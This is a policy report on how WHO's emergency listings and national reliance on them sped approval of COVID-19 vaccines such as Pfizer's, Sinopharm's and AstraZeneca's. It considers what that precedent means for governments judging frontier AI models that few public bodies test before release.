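# Emergency reliance on WHO vaccine listings during COVID-19 as a precedent for fast decisions on AI models

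## Emergency approval and reliance, for vaccines and for AI models

In an emergency, a government may have to decide on a product it cannot examine in time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the product was a vaccine. People were dying while officials read the data, and most countries lacked both the staff and the files for a full review. In 2021, most of them relied on the findings of the World Health Organization (WHO) or of a few well-resourced national regulators. Governments in 2026 face a similar problem with frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability when released. A few public bodies test some of these models before release, but other governments learn what a new model can do at about the same time as its first customers.

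Delay can do harm in both fields. If a country had spent six months on its own review of a good vaccine, people would have died whom the vaccine could have protected. The harm from delaying an AI model is harder to measure. Firms and public offices go without a useful tool, and the people who defend computer networks may go without it while attackers in other countries already have it. Approving a faulty product too quickly also does harm, and a state that relied on somebody else's review suffers that harm at home.

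### Licences, emergency authorizations and the WHO listing

In ordinary times, a vaccine needs a licence, called a marketing authorization, to reach the public. The manufacturer sends a dossier on the vaccine's quality, safety and efficacy to the national regulator, which decides whether the country may use it. The regulator's staff assess the dossier, and inspectors check the factory against good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for medicine factories. The process is slow, especially in poorer countries. Humphreys (2020), in *Accelerating regulation in response to COVID-19*, reported an estimate that medicines and vaccines take four to seven years on average to be registered in low- and middle-income countries, counted from the end of the large trials and the assembly of the dossier. The estimate adds together the time for approval in the country of manufacture, a check by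 WHO and approval in the country that wants the product, so some of the delay comes from several bodies examining the same product.

An emergency authorization is a national regulator's temporary permission to use a product on less evidence than a full licence needs. The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), a forum for the heads of medicines regulators, collected the rules of eleven countries, the European Union and WHO. According to ICMRA's *Deep dive report on the review of provisions and procedures* (2021), most accepted interim results from phase 3 trials, the large trials that show whether a vaccine protects people. The regulator had to find that the potential benefits outweighed the known risks during the pandemic. The manufacturer had to continue its trials, report on safety and supply further data, such as how long the vaccine keeps. Most regulators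 could enforce these duties by law and revoke the permission, which usually ran for one year. ICMRA also reported that its members had maintained their standards and had loosened only procedures and the timing of data. This is the regulators' account of their own conduct, and they still had less data when they decided on interim results.

WHO's Emergency Use Listing (EUL) is a finding that an unlicensed product's likely benefits outweigh its risks in a public health emergency. WHO launched the procedure in 2014 in response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and Humphreys notes that WHO used it for diagnostic kits in that epidemic and in the 2016 Zika outbreak. WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* justifies this standard on the grounds that communities and health authorities may tolerate less certainty about a product when a disease does great harm and few alternatives exist. A listing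 lasts a year, and WHO can extend it.

The listing is advice to states. ICMRA describes it as "not an authorisation per se", and WHO (2020) left each country to decide whether to base a national emergency authorization on it. WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure for vaccines* names member states and the United Nations agencies that buy medical products as its intended users. The agencies need some basis for judging whether an unlicensed vaccine is acceptable.

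"Stringent regulatory authority" was WHO's label at the time for regulators whose reviews others could trust. WHO (2021) defined it by membership rather than performance. The label covered the regulators that belonged, before 23 October 2015, to an international council that writes shared technical standards for medicines: those of the European Union, the United States and Japan. It also covered the regulators of Switzerland and Canada as observers, and those of Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway through binding agreements with a member. It excluded the regulators of China, India and Russia, each of which later exported COVID-19 vaccines of its own. WHO has since moved to replace the label with "WHO-listed authority", a term that a draft WHO policy attributes to a wish for a more transparent and equitable measure of how regulators perform.

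COVAX was the international scheme that bought and distributed COVID-19 vaccines, mainly to poorer countries. It had shipped more than 1.3 billion doses by March 2022, according to *Strengthening Vaccine Regulation* (Ostad Ali Dehaghi, Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 194 national regulators and is the fullest count of how countries approved the vaccines. Several of its authors, including the first, work in the WHO department responsible for regulation and prequalification (WHO's standing programme for assessing medical products). Their praise for the listing therefore deserves somewhat less weight, though their affiliation is less likely to have affected the counts.

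### Reliance, recognition and import permits

Reliance means that an authority gives significant weight to another body's assessment but, in WHO's definition, "remains independent, responsible and accountable for the decisions taken". The body whose assessment others use is the reference reviewer, which can be a national regulator, a regional one such as the European Medicines Agency, or WHO itself.

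A regulator that relies on another's review must always verify what WHO calls "sameness", meaning that the product has the same composition, strength, manufacturing process and suppliers of active ingredient as the one the reference reviewer assessed. It may also ask whether the finding holds locally, since the population, the other medicines in use and the climate in which the vaccine is stored can all differ. A more cautious regulator reads the reference reviewer's report and reassesses part of the data, or splits a joint review with neighbouring regulators. These checks require competent staff and access to the full report, and WHO lists missing or confidential reports among the main barriers to reliance.

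Recognition goes further than reliance, because one regulator accepts another's decision without making any additional assessment. It usually needs binding legal provisions. Two states that recognize each other's decisions must first show that their systems are equivalent, which always takes considerable resources and sometimes takes years of preparation. An import permit only allows a product into the country, and an official can issue one without making any assessment.

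During the pandemic these differences showed up as differences in time. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues sorted countries into three groups:

- Some required only an import permit once WHO or a stringent regulatory authority had cleared the vaccine. They typically took 1 to 5 days, and in some of them the health ministry or the cabinet gave the permission in place of the regulator.
- Others used the earlier assessments to issue an emergency authorization or conditional licence of their own, in 5 to 30 days.
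- The rest assessed the manufacturer's dossier themselves or through a regional body, and this took longest.

The study treats the import-permit route as a kind of recognition, but the route fits WHO's own definition loosely at best. Recognition is supposed to rest on evidence that the reference reviewer's requirements satisfy the recognizing regulator's own. A government that clears a vaccine in a day or two has probably done little more than check that the name on the shipment matches the name on the listing. That may have been the right choice in early 2021, but it leaves unclear who in the country would notice if the finding behind the listing no longer held. A regulator that has read the assessment knows which assumptions the finding depends on, such as the strain of virus in the trials or the factory that made the doses, and can monitor them.

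A regulator can also rely on a decision that itself relied on another regulator's review. According to ICMRA, WHO uses the evaluations of other trusted regulators whenever it can, and concentrates its own effort on whether the product, its packaging and its safety monitoring suit poorer countries. When it does, a ministry that acts on a WHO listing is relying indirectly on a review done in Europe or the United States. WHO recommends going back to the original assessment but accepts that this will not always happen. Relying on earlier reviews is efficient, but if ten governments agree because they all used one review, their agreement provides no more evidence than that review did.

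None of this guidance discussed emergencies at length. WHO's considerations contain one sentence about them, saying that reliance matters even more then. Regulators have been wary of relying on each other too heavily. In ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance*, they endorsed the practice but added that it should not replace the continuous development of a regulator's own expertise.

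### How many countries could review a vaccine

WHO uses a standard benchmarking tool to grade national regulators on four levels of maturity. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues report how the 194 regulators in their study split across those levels.

| Maturity level | What it means | Regulators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 111 | 57% |
| 2 | An evolving system that performs some essential functions | 25 | 13% |
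| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | 33 | 17% |
| 4 (highest) | Advanced performance and continuous improvement | 25 | 13% |

So 136 of the 194, or seven in ten, fell short of a stable and well-functioning system. The grade covers all of a regulator's work, from licensing factories to tracking side effects, and does not directly measure whether it could have judged a new kind of vaccine on interim trial data. A WHO expert gave Humphreys a different estimate, that about a third of national regulators cannot perform even core functions such as assessing a product. On either figure, not every country could have reviewed every vaccine.

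The number of separate full reviews was smaller still. In the regional breakdown by Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues, 34 countries, all in WHO's European region, approved vaccines based on their own or a collective regional evaluation. That figure overstates the number of separate reviews in Europe, because members of the European Union share a central assessment. The breakdown must also be incomplete, because the United States, for one, reviewed several vaccines itself.

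Even capable regulators ran short of time. South Africa's regulator received about 250 applications a month for medical products from April 2020, up from about 20, and a senior manager there told Humphreys that reliance avoided duplicated work while preserving "regulatory sovereignty". Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues found that many regulators never received an application from a vaccine manufacturer, so they had no dossier to review. They argue that no company can apply to so many countries at once in an emergency. WHO partly addressed this with a secure portal where regulators who signed confidentiality agreements could read dossiers and assessment reports, if the manufacturer consented. According to ICMRA, this removed the need for separate applications in most countries.

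### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. For instance, a tester might measure how far the model can get in breaking into a computer system and how easily a user can get around its refusals. Developers run such tests, but few governments do.

The most established public tester of AI models is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023. It had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also point to its main weakness, which is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It therefore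 tests what developers choose to show it, and in the autumn of 2026 its access to new models lapsed for 17 days. A developer that turns AISI away can still release its model in Britain, whereas a vaccine manufacturer that refuses to submit its data gets no licence.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Its testing is also voluntary for companies, under a framework that the White House finalized in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework by September. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, says officials had asked the centre's staff to also report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026),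 describes a "tiny" division without a permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The end of publication may be the most serious of these problems for other countries hoping to rely on the centre's work, because they need to see its findings to use them.

An international network does exist, and AI Security Institute (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods, and NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced one result, a list of key practices and unsettled questions in measuring what AI can do. Members also test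 models together. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network's work is more like that of the standards council behind WHO's old label than like a WHO listing. Membership does not guarantee early access to anyone's models either.

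No international body lists AI models the way WHO listed vaccines. A government without its own testing body cannot look up a time-limited finding that a model's likely benefits outweigh its risks, or ask to read the report behind it. AISI has shared its results mainly within the British government and with AI companies, though the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also mentions international counterparts as recipients. The British government decides what to share and with whom, and other countries must rely on the developer's own account and press reports.

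Time pressure is also greater for AI models than for vaccines. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, less than the one-year life of a WHO listing. A government may learn little about a new model from a careful review of the one it replaces.

Whether AI needs its own version of the Emergency Use Listing depends partly on how well the listing served the countries that used it, and their experience was mixed. Some got a working vaccine weeks earlier. Others relied on a sound finding that new evidence soon superseded, accepted a vaccine whose reviewers had not seen all the data, or discovered after authorization that a factory was at fault. Each government had to decide, usually within days, when it was reasonable to act on someone else's fast review. Governments assessing a new frontier model now face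 the same question.

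## How the World Health Organization listed Pfizer's and Sinopharm's vaccines

WHO put the vaccine from the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on its emergency list on 31 December 2020. It added a vaccine from Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned company, on 7 May 2021. WHO applied the same procedure and test both times, but other regulators had done far more of the work on the first vaccine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews medicines for the European Union, examined Pfizer's vaccine at the same time as WHO. Neither EMA nor the American regulator had reviewed Sinopharm's, so WHO had to judge it largely on its own.

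### A procedure with one earlier vaccine

Before COVID-19, WHO had almost no experience using the Emergency Use Listing for vaccines. During the West African Ebola epidemic, under an earlier version of the rules, it received two applications for vaccines and listed neither. WHO revised the procedure after a consultation in Geneva in 2017, partly so that experts could assess products before an emergency began and decide quickly once it had. They could not assess COVID-19 vaccines in advance, because work on those vaccines began only after the emergency did.

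The first vaccine WHO listed for emergency use was a new oral polio vaccine, in November 2020, according to *WHO PQ*, a set of slides from WHO's vaccine assessment team (Lapujade, 2022). The Indonesian manufacturer Bio Farma had submitted the application. The vaccine is meant for outbreaks that start when the weakened virus in an older oral vaccine regains its strength and spreads. *Recommendations for acceleration of vaccine development and emergency use filings for COVID-19*, by Thiel, Selwyn and colleagues (2021), drew lessons from the application for developers of COVID-19 vaccines. Several of these researchers worked at the Gates Foundation, which had supported the application.

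Thiel and colleagues mainly warned about manufacturing. WHO would accept early evidence that a vaccine worked, but the plant still had to meet ordinary commercial standards. When WHO's inspectors could not travel during the pandemic, the Indonesian regulator helped with the inspections they would normally have made. Thiel and colleagues also expected that some of the leading COVID-19 vaccines would go to a stringent regulatory authority instead of seeking a WHO listing, but Pfizer and BioNTech did both.

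### The steps of a listing

To be eligible, a vaccine must target a serious disease that could cause an epidemic and that existing products have failed to stop. The factory must comply with good manufacturing practice. The remaining trials must already be running, and the manufacturer must promise to finish developing the vaccine and to apply for prequalification once it is licensed. WHO can consider a vaccine that does not meet one of these conditions if the manufacturer justifies the exception.

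WHO then decides how much of the review to do itself. Under its rules, this depends on whether a stringent authority has authorized the vaccine for emergency use and agreed to share its reports, and on whether WHO has already prequalified another vaccine from the same manufacturer.

- If both are true, WHO starts from the other regulator's reports. It adds a check of practical matters such as dosage, storage temperature and the kind of syringe.
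- If WHO knows the manufacturer but has no stringent authority's review to use, it assesses the application itself and can rely on its own past inspections of the company.
- If WHO has never prequalified a vaccine from the manufacturer, it reviews the whole application and inspects the factory, even where a stringent authority has already said yes.

So under WHO's written rules, a good review from Europe or the United States was not enough to exempt a new company from inspection. WHO also wanted some experience with the company.

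A manufacturer can send its data in instalments, an arrangement called rolling submission. Reviewers can then start on the laboratory and factory data, which are usually ready before the large trial ends. The data go to a product evaluation group of up to ten outside experts in manufacturing, clinical trials, safety monitoring and infectious disease. The group normally has three months, or one month if the emergency has already begun. It sends questions to the manufacturer only through WHO's staff. There can be several rounds of questions, so the actual length of a review depends heavily on how quickly the manufacturer answers.

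A second body, the technical advisory group, makes the risk-benefit judgement. It considers the experts' report, asks for more information if necessary, and recommends whether WHO should list the vaccine and on what conditions. In principle it has five working days after its meeting to make this recommendation. At least one member comes from a national regulator in an affected country. Two members of the first group also sit on the second, which saves time but makes the second group's view less independent. Both groups work by consensus and note any dissent in their reports. WHO makes the decision and is not bound by their recommendations.

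One regulator, which WHO calls the regulator of record or of reference, remains responsible for overseeing each vaccine. For Pfizer's vaccine this was EMA, and for Sinopharm's it was China's National Medical Products Administration. If WHO has used the shorter route, the manufacturer must get this regulator to accept any later change to the vaccine and then notify WHO. A country that relies on a listing therefore also relies on the regulator of record for as long as it uses the vaccine.

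### Pfizer's vaccine, with EMA alongside

BioNTech, the formal applicant, sent WHO data packages dated 20 November and 9, 11 and 24 December 2020 while also submitting data to EMA, according to WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of Tozinameran* (2020; tozinameran is the vaccine's generic name). WHO took part in EMA's meetings and could read the company's answers to EMA's questions, and it said this access helped settle the outstanding points on quality. WHO listed the vaccine 41 days after the first package. *A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries* (Suphap, Luksameesate and colleagues, 2025) found that regulators took 10 to 84 days to review their first COVID-19 vaccine, so WHO's pace was ordinary for the time.

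There was strong evidence that Pfizer's vaccine prevented symptomatic COVID-19. The phase 3 trial had 43,651 participants in six countries, half of whom received a placebo. Among the 36,523 included in the final efficacy analysis, there were 8 cases of symptomatic COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 95.0% (95% interval 90.3% to 97.6%). About 8,000 participants were over 65, and efficacy in that age group was 94.7%, although the interval was wide (66.7% to 99.9%). The median follow-up was only two months, and the trial had not tested efficacy in people over 85.

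WHO's reviewers focused on what a European review was likely to leave out. They found the company's plan for managing risks "clearly focused on Europe and in the United States" and its safety monitoring insufficient for poorer countries. Many countries in Africa and Latin America lacked adequate systems for collecting reports of side effects, and some had no figures for how common the relevant illnesses were before vaccination. The reviewers also doubted that the trial results would fully apply to populations with more malnutrition and other infections. They asked for safety studies outside Europe and the United States.

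They could also learn from countries that had already begun vaccinating. In the trial, investigators had linked no case of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, to the vaccine. By 19 December, American officials had counted six cases among the first 272,001 people vaccinated in the United States. WHO therefore asked for trained staff at vaccination sites and at least 15 minutes of observation after each injection. A country that waited for the listing got the vaccine a few weeks later, but received this advice with it.

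Several governments authorized Pfizer's vaccine before WHO listed it. According to Suphap and colleagues, Britain did so on 2 December, Canada on 9 December, the United States on 11 December and Singapore on 14 December. WHO also named Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Mexico, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia among the countries whose regulators had endorsed emergency use.

WHO's own review still had gaps when its advisers recommended the vaccine. WHO had sent BioNTech a list of clinical comments and questions on 18 December and had received no reply four days later. EMA, WHO's reference reviewer, had recommended a conditional licence through its committee on 21 December, but WHO did not yet have the committee's approval document, so the advisers had not read the finished review. Both expert groups still supported a listing, provided the company supplied the missing information afterwards. Some of it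 may have arrived in the nine days before the decision. Given a 95% effect in a trial of that size, it is hard to think of an answer to WHO's questions that would have changed the outcome.

### Sinopharm's vaccine, without a stringent review

On 31 December 2020, WHO listed Pfizer's vaccine and China authorized Sinopharm's. A photograph published with Keaten's Associated Press report, *WHO panel OKs emergency use of China's Sinopharm vaccine* (2021), shows that Serbia was giving the Sinopharm vaccine in January 2021. WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) reports that by 29 April 2021, when WHO's vaccine advisers met, 45 countries and jurisdictions had authorized it and more than 65 million doses had been given. Those 45 could not have based their decisions on the WHO listing, which came later. The listing mattered more to countries that had waited and to COVAX, because *WHO approves Chinese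 COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use*, from UN News, describes a listing as a prerequisite for inclusion in the scheme.

WHO's label did not cover the Chinese regulator, so WHO could not start from that regulator's reports. Its own staff and outside experts assessed the trial data and the manufacturing file, and it sent inspectors. Yang Xiaoming, the head of Sinopharm's vaccine business, told CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, that the inspectors came to the Beijing plant on Lunar New Year's Day. WHO had already inspected the manufacturer in 2017 for an oral polio vaccine, and it dates the COVID-19 inspection to 2021. Yang also pointed to a certificate of good manufacturing practice that Hungary, an EU member, had issued in April. The certificate gave some outside confirmation of the factory's standards, but it did not show whether the vaccine protects people.

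The main trial took place in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Egypt and Jordan. It enrolled 45,000 healthy adults and tested two Sinopharm vaccines against a placebo. The efficacy analysis for the vaccine WHO was considering compared 13,765 vaccinated people with a placebo group of the same size. There were 21 cases of COVID-19 among the vaccinated and 95 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 78.1% (64.9% to 86.3%). WHO's policy advice gave the figure as 79%. Three vaccinated people were hospitalized, compared with 14 in the placebo group. There were no severe cases among the vaccinated and two in the placebo group, too few to measure an effect.

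At the time of review, the Sinopharm trial had longer follow-up than Pfizer's, with a median of 112 days. Its weakness was that it underrepresented several groups. Only about one in six of the vaccinated participants in the analysis was a woman. Few participants had diabetes, high blood pressure or other conditions that make COVID-19 more dangerous, and hardly any were old.

### The evidence for people over 60

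Of the 13,765 vaccinated people in the efficacy analysis for Sinopharm's vaccine, 209 were aged 60 or over, as were 206 people in the placebo group. None of these older participants caught COVID-19, so the trial gave no estimate of how well the vaccine protected older people. The safety data were a little better, covering 546 people of that age who had received the vaccine on any schedule. Health ministries most needed an answer for this group, since COVID-19 killed mainly older people.

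The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), a standing WHO panel, recommends who should receive a vaccine and how. It is separate from the groups that advise on listing. A SAGE working group graded its confidence in the Sinopharm evidence as follows.

| Group | Confidence that two doses prevent COVID-19 | Confidence that the risk of serious side effects is low |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 59 | High | Moderate |
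| Adults aged 60 and over | Low | Very low |
| People with illnesses that raise the risk of severe COVID-19 | Very low | Very low |

The working group had some indirect evidence. Older volunteers produced antibodies, though fewer than younger ones. Bahrain, which was already using the vaccine, supplied data on people tested for the virus. Among those aged 60 and over, 65 of the 393 who tested positive had received both doses, compared with 238 of the 348 who tested negative. The working group reported an effectiveness of 91% based on these data.

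That figure may be biased, because people who choose vaccination may also avoid infection in other ways or get tested for different reasons than unvaccinated people. The same method gave 90% for all adults in Bahrain, well above the 78% in the trial, which suggests that it overstated the effect. The group also had reports from China of side effects in 79 people after 1.1 million doses given to people over 60. So few reports could mean that the vaccine was very safe or that many side effects went unreported.

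WHO nevertheless set no upper age limit. In its 7 May announcement, it argued that early data and antibody results made protection in older people likely, and that there was no theoretical reason to expect the vaccine's safety profile to differ in that group. It recommended that countries giving the vaccine to older people monitor its safety and effectiveness. The same day, Health Policy Watch's *Chinese Sinopharm Vaccine Gets WHO Green Light* highlighted the small number of older participants.

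The decision to list Sinopharm's vaccine was defensible despite weak evidence, because in May 2021 many countries had no other vaccine for their older citizens, and one of uncertain effectiveness was very probably better than none. The request for monitoring is harder to accept as a safeguard, because it left part of the work of filling the gap in evidence to the governments least able to do it. Only months earlier, WHO's reviewers had written about Pfizer's vaccine that many of the countries likely to depend on a listing could not collect monitoring data properly.

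### Sinovac and the third dose

WHO listed a second Chinese vaccine, made by Sinovac, on 1 June 2021. Like Sinopharm's, it contained inactivated whole virus and had the Chinese regulator as its regulator of record. Inspectors from WHO and South Africa had visited the Beijing factory from 15 to 18 February, with Chinese officials observing. According to WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of COVID-19 Vaccine (Vero Cell), Inactivated* (2021), Sinovac satisfactorily addressed "the majority" of the manufacturing issues the inspectors raised. WHO had already prequalified a hepatitis A vaccine made with the same technology, so its rules arguably did not require a new inspection.

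Efficacy varied widely across the three large trials, from 50.65% in Brazil to 65.30% in Indonesia and 83.50% in Turkey. In its announcement, carried by ReliefWeb, WHO reported that the vaccine was 51% effective against symptomatic disease and 100% effective against severe disease and hospitalization in the population studied. WHO's reviewers also noted that Sinovac tested a two-week gap between doses in the large trials because it allowed faster vaccination, even though early trials had shown a stronger antibody response with a four-week gap.

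These trials also included few people over 60, and WHO again set no age limit, for much the same reason. By then the vaccine was in use in 22 territories, including Chile, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, according to a count by the news agency AFP cited in Millard (2021). Indonesia had authorized it in January and Thailand in February.

In October 2021, five months after the Sinopharm listing, SAGE recommended a third dose, as part of the basic course, for people aged 60 and over who had received either Chinese vaccine. It advised countries to give two doses to as many older people as possible before giving third doses, starting with the oldest. Countries that had planned for and bought two doses per older person now needed 50% more for that group. The spring decision may still have been right, since two doses may well have saved many lives in the meantime.

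WHO's documents are inconsistent about which ages the listings covered. SAGE had recommended both vaccines for all adults, but Lapujade's slides, from November 2022, show the two listings as limited to ages 18 to 59, with use in older people still "under review". The slides contain errors, such as attaching another company's brand name to Sinovac's vaccine, but a status table from WHO (2024) also gives ages 3 to 59 for that vaccine. WHO's *COVID-19 Vaccine (Vero Cell), Inactivated*, the product page for Sinopharm's vaccine, gives three years and older with no upper limit. Health ministries could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about vaccinating a 70-year-old, depending on whether they followed the policy advice or the listing table.

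### After the listing

*Fast-tracking of PQ/Emergency use listing (EUL)* (Rodriguez, 2021), a presentation by the leader of WHO's vaccine assessment team, describes the conditions attached to a listing. Manufacturers had to report serious side effects within 15 days of learning of them, file safety reports every month and a fuller review of benefits and risks every six months, and pass on complaints about quality. They also had to supply new data on shelf life, other groups of patients and new variants of the virus. Pfizer's conditions included reporting the outcomes of pregnancies during the trial and submitting a final trial report by December 2023, three years after the listing.

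Manufacturers also had to tell WHO about changes to their vaccines. WHO's rules allow a manufacturer to apply before it has settled its production process. BioNTech, for example, had made its trial doses in smaller batches than its commercial doses, and planned further comparisons between the two. Companies also added factories, changed pack sizes and extended shelf lives. Rodriguez counted more than 152 changes by October 2021, and Lapujade counted 454 submissions after listing by November 2022. From January 2022, WHO stopped accepting this material in instalments, according to its *Post EUL Submissions Procedure* (2022).

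These changes matter as much as the original finding to a country that relies on the listing, because the doses that reach its clinics a year later may come from a plant that was not yet making vaccines when WHO's experts signed their report. By late 2022, more than 70 sites were making the listed vaccines.

WHO can reconsider a listing before its year ends if new data could alter the decision. It can restrict or withdraw a listing if the manufacturer does not resolve a problem, and it can publicly warn buyers if the manufacturer responds too slowly. It did not have to use the strongest of these powers against Pfizer, Sinopharm or Sinovac, but it suspended and later removed Covaxin, an Indian vaccine.

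### Eleven listings and the value of an earlier review

WHO listed ten COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2021, including AstraZeneca's in February of that year, and an eleventh, from the Chinese company CanSino, in 2022. Lapujade counts two that use messenger RNA, including Pfizer's, four that use a harmless virus as a carrier, three that use inactivated virus and two that use a purified protein, and treats versions of the same vaccine from different manufacturers as separate listings. WHO worked with 19 regulators of reference, most often EMA. It stopped taking new applications once COVID-19 no longer counted as an international emergency.

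The time between the regulator of record's decision and WHO's roughly indicates how much the earlier review helped WHO. At the extreme, WHO listed Nuvaxovid, from the American company Novavax, on the day that EMA approved it, according to LSW Life Science World's *WHO lists 10th COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use* (2021).

| Vaccine | Regulator of record | Its decision | WHO listing | Days between |
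|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | EMA | 21 December 2020 | 31 December 2020 | 10 |
| Sinopharm | China | 31 December 2020 | 7 May 2021 | 127 |
| Sinovac | China | 9 February 2021 | 1 June 2021 | 112 |
| Nuvaxovid | EMA | December 2021 | December 2021 | 0 |

Part of the difference may have other causes, such as when each company applied and how fast it answered questions. Still, a gap of about four months is much longer than one of ten days or less, and the longer gap affected vaccines that many poorer countries were waiting for. WHO could be very quick when it worked beside a trusted partner, but it was slower without one. It listed Sinovac's vaccine 106 days after its inspectors arrived at the factory, while none of the regulators that Suphap and colleagues studied took more than 84 days for a first vaccine.

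### Thin and unpublished data

One of critics' two complaints about the Sinopharm listing was that there was too little data. WHO largely conceded this for older people, women and the chronically ill, but replied in its interim advice (WHO, 2021) that the known benefits outweighed the risks "that are known or considered possible". The data support that conclusion for healthy adults under 60, but for everyone else it was a judgement about likelihood, as WHO's own grades of the evidence show.

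The other complaint was that outsiders could not check the evidence. Keaten reported at the time of the listing that Sinopharm had released very little data publicly. But when WHO listed the vaccine on 7 May, it also put online the evidence summary that SAGE had used, *Background document on the inactivated COVID-19 vaccine BIBP* (2021). Anyone could then read that the efficacy analysis included 209 vaccinated people over 60. The complaint applies more strongly to the 45 governments that had authorized the vaccine earlier, when the public had much less information.

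The manufacturer signs an agreement that lets WHO decide what to publish, including a negative result, except for trade secrets and commercially sensitive information. National regulators could see more through WHO's confidential portal. By November 2022, WHO had given 101 countries access to at least one dossier, including 63 with access to Pfizer's and 61 with access to Sinopharm's. Regulators with access may not have read the files, which are so long that a small office could hardly get through them in a week.

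Some regulators also passed on WHO's public findings. Peru's medicines authority posted a Spanish text of the Sinopharm report, *Recomendación para un EUL de la vacuna BIBP COVID-19*. It states that a lack of data had prevented any estimate of efficacy in people aged 60 and over. It also reports that the company had resolved most of the deficiencies found during the assessment, which leaves the status of the rest unclear.

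The experts' discussions remained secret, and WHO could decide whether to publish their reports, including any dissent. WHO's public report on Pfizer's vaccine is dated 26 January 2021 and the one on Sinovac's 28 June 2021, each almost four weeks after the listing. Earlier versions may have circulated among regulators, but the many governments that issued import permits within a few days of the announcement could not count on having a public report to show their citizens.

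## How 101 countries cleared the AstraZeneca vaccine in 15 days

On 15 February 2021, WHO listed two versions of the AstraZeneca-Oxford vaccine, one made by SK Bioscience in South Korea and the other by the Serum Institute of India. Fifteen days later, 101 of the 145 countries and territories seeking doses through COVAX had cleared the vaccine for use or import. WHO staff and the drug industry have presented this as a success for reliance. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from reliance, because some regulators that did their own reviews in the same months were about as quick.

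Many of these governments had no vaccine. Shortly before the listing, WHO's director-general said that almost 130 countries, home to 2.5 billion people, had not given any doses (Medical Xpress, 2021). AstraZeneca's vaccine suited poorer countries because clinics could keep it in an ordinary refrigerator for at least six months (BioPharma-Reporter, *WHO authorizes AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use*, 2021). COVAX's first allocation set aside 237 million doses for 142 participants through May (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *COVAX*, 2021).

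COVAX would not deliver to a country until its government had authorized the vaccine. Gavi (2021), the vaccine alliance that helped lead COVAX, pointed out that governments could speed this up by issuing a special authorization based on the WHO listing.

More than 50 countries, including Britain, India, Argentina and Mexico, had already authorized the vaccine before WHO listed it, according to WHYY's *UN authorizes AstraZeneca’s COVID vaccine for emergency use*. But an earlier authorization did not necessarily cover the doses COVAX was about to send. Rodriguez lists EMA as a regulator of record for AstraZeneca's own version but not for the Serum Institute's. India's regulator, which was not on WHO's list of stringent authorities, oversaw that version. A ministry that trusted European reviews therefore still had good reason to want WHO's finding if its doses were coming from India.

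### Where the 145 countries stood on 2 March

The count comes from a WHO-led study of 194 national regulators by Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues. The figure of ten countries in the third row below is the 101 minus the first two groups.

| Position 15 days after the listing | Countries and territories | Share of the 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Required only an import permit | 28 | 19% |
| Approved within two to seven days | 63 | 43% |
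| Approved later, but within 15 days | 10 | 7% |
| Not approved, although the country accepted an expedited route | 21 | 14% |
| Not approved, and no expedited route | 23 | 16% |

People retelling the story tend to leave out the 28 import permits. Rodriguez told vaccine manufacturers in October 2021 that more than 100 countries had granted emergency authorizations within 15 days. By the study's figures, at most 73 did. The other 28 let the vaccine in without making their own finding about its benefits and risks. A 2023 review from the drug industry's point of view, *Medicinal Product Development and Regulatory Agilities Implemented During the Early Phases* (Geraci, Bernat and colleagues), credited WHO's listings with authorizations in over 100 low- and middle-income countries, "many" of them within 15 days.

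Countries that based their own authorization on an earlier review typically took 5 to 30 days, so a week was fast even for them. Whether countries used this route, known as reliance, or required only an import permit varied by region. In the Americas, 30 countries approved vaccines through reliance and none used import permits alone. In Europe, 14 countries required only a permit. In Africa, 11 countries used reliance, 11 required only a permit, and 12 had an expedited route but had not yet approved the vaccine. Those 12 were more than half of all countries in that position. The regional figures add up to 98 approvals and permits instead of 101, and the study does not explain the difference.

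It also does not explain why 21 countries with a fast route did not use it within the 15 days. Some may have had no shipment that made a decision urgent. The 23 countries without a fast route probably lack one for different reasons. Some may have outdated laws, while others may have regulators that prefer to do their own reviews.

WHO had prepared for the approvals well before it listed the vaccine. It included regulators from every region in its assessment, so some national officials already knew the file. After a listing, WHO staff shared the reports, held workshops, talked to countries individually and helped with the paperwork for each shipment. By October 2021 they had shared more than 400 reports on COVID-19 vaccines with over 100 countries.

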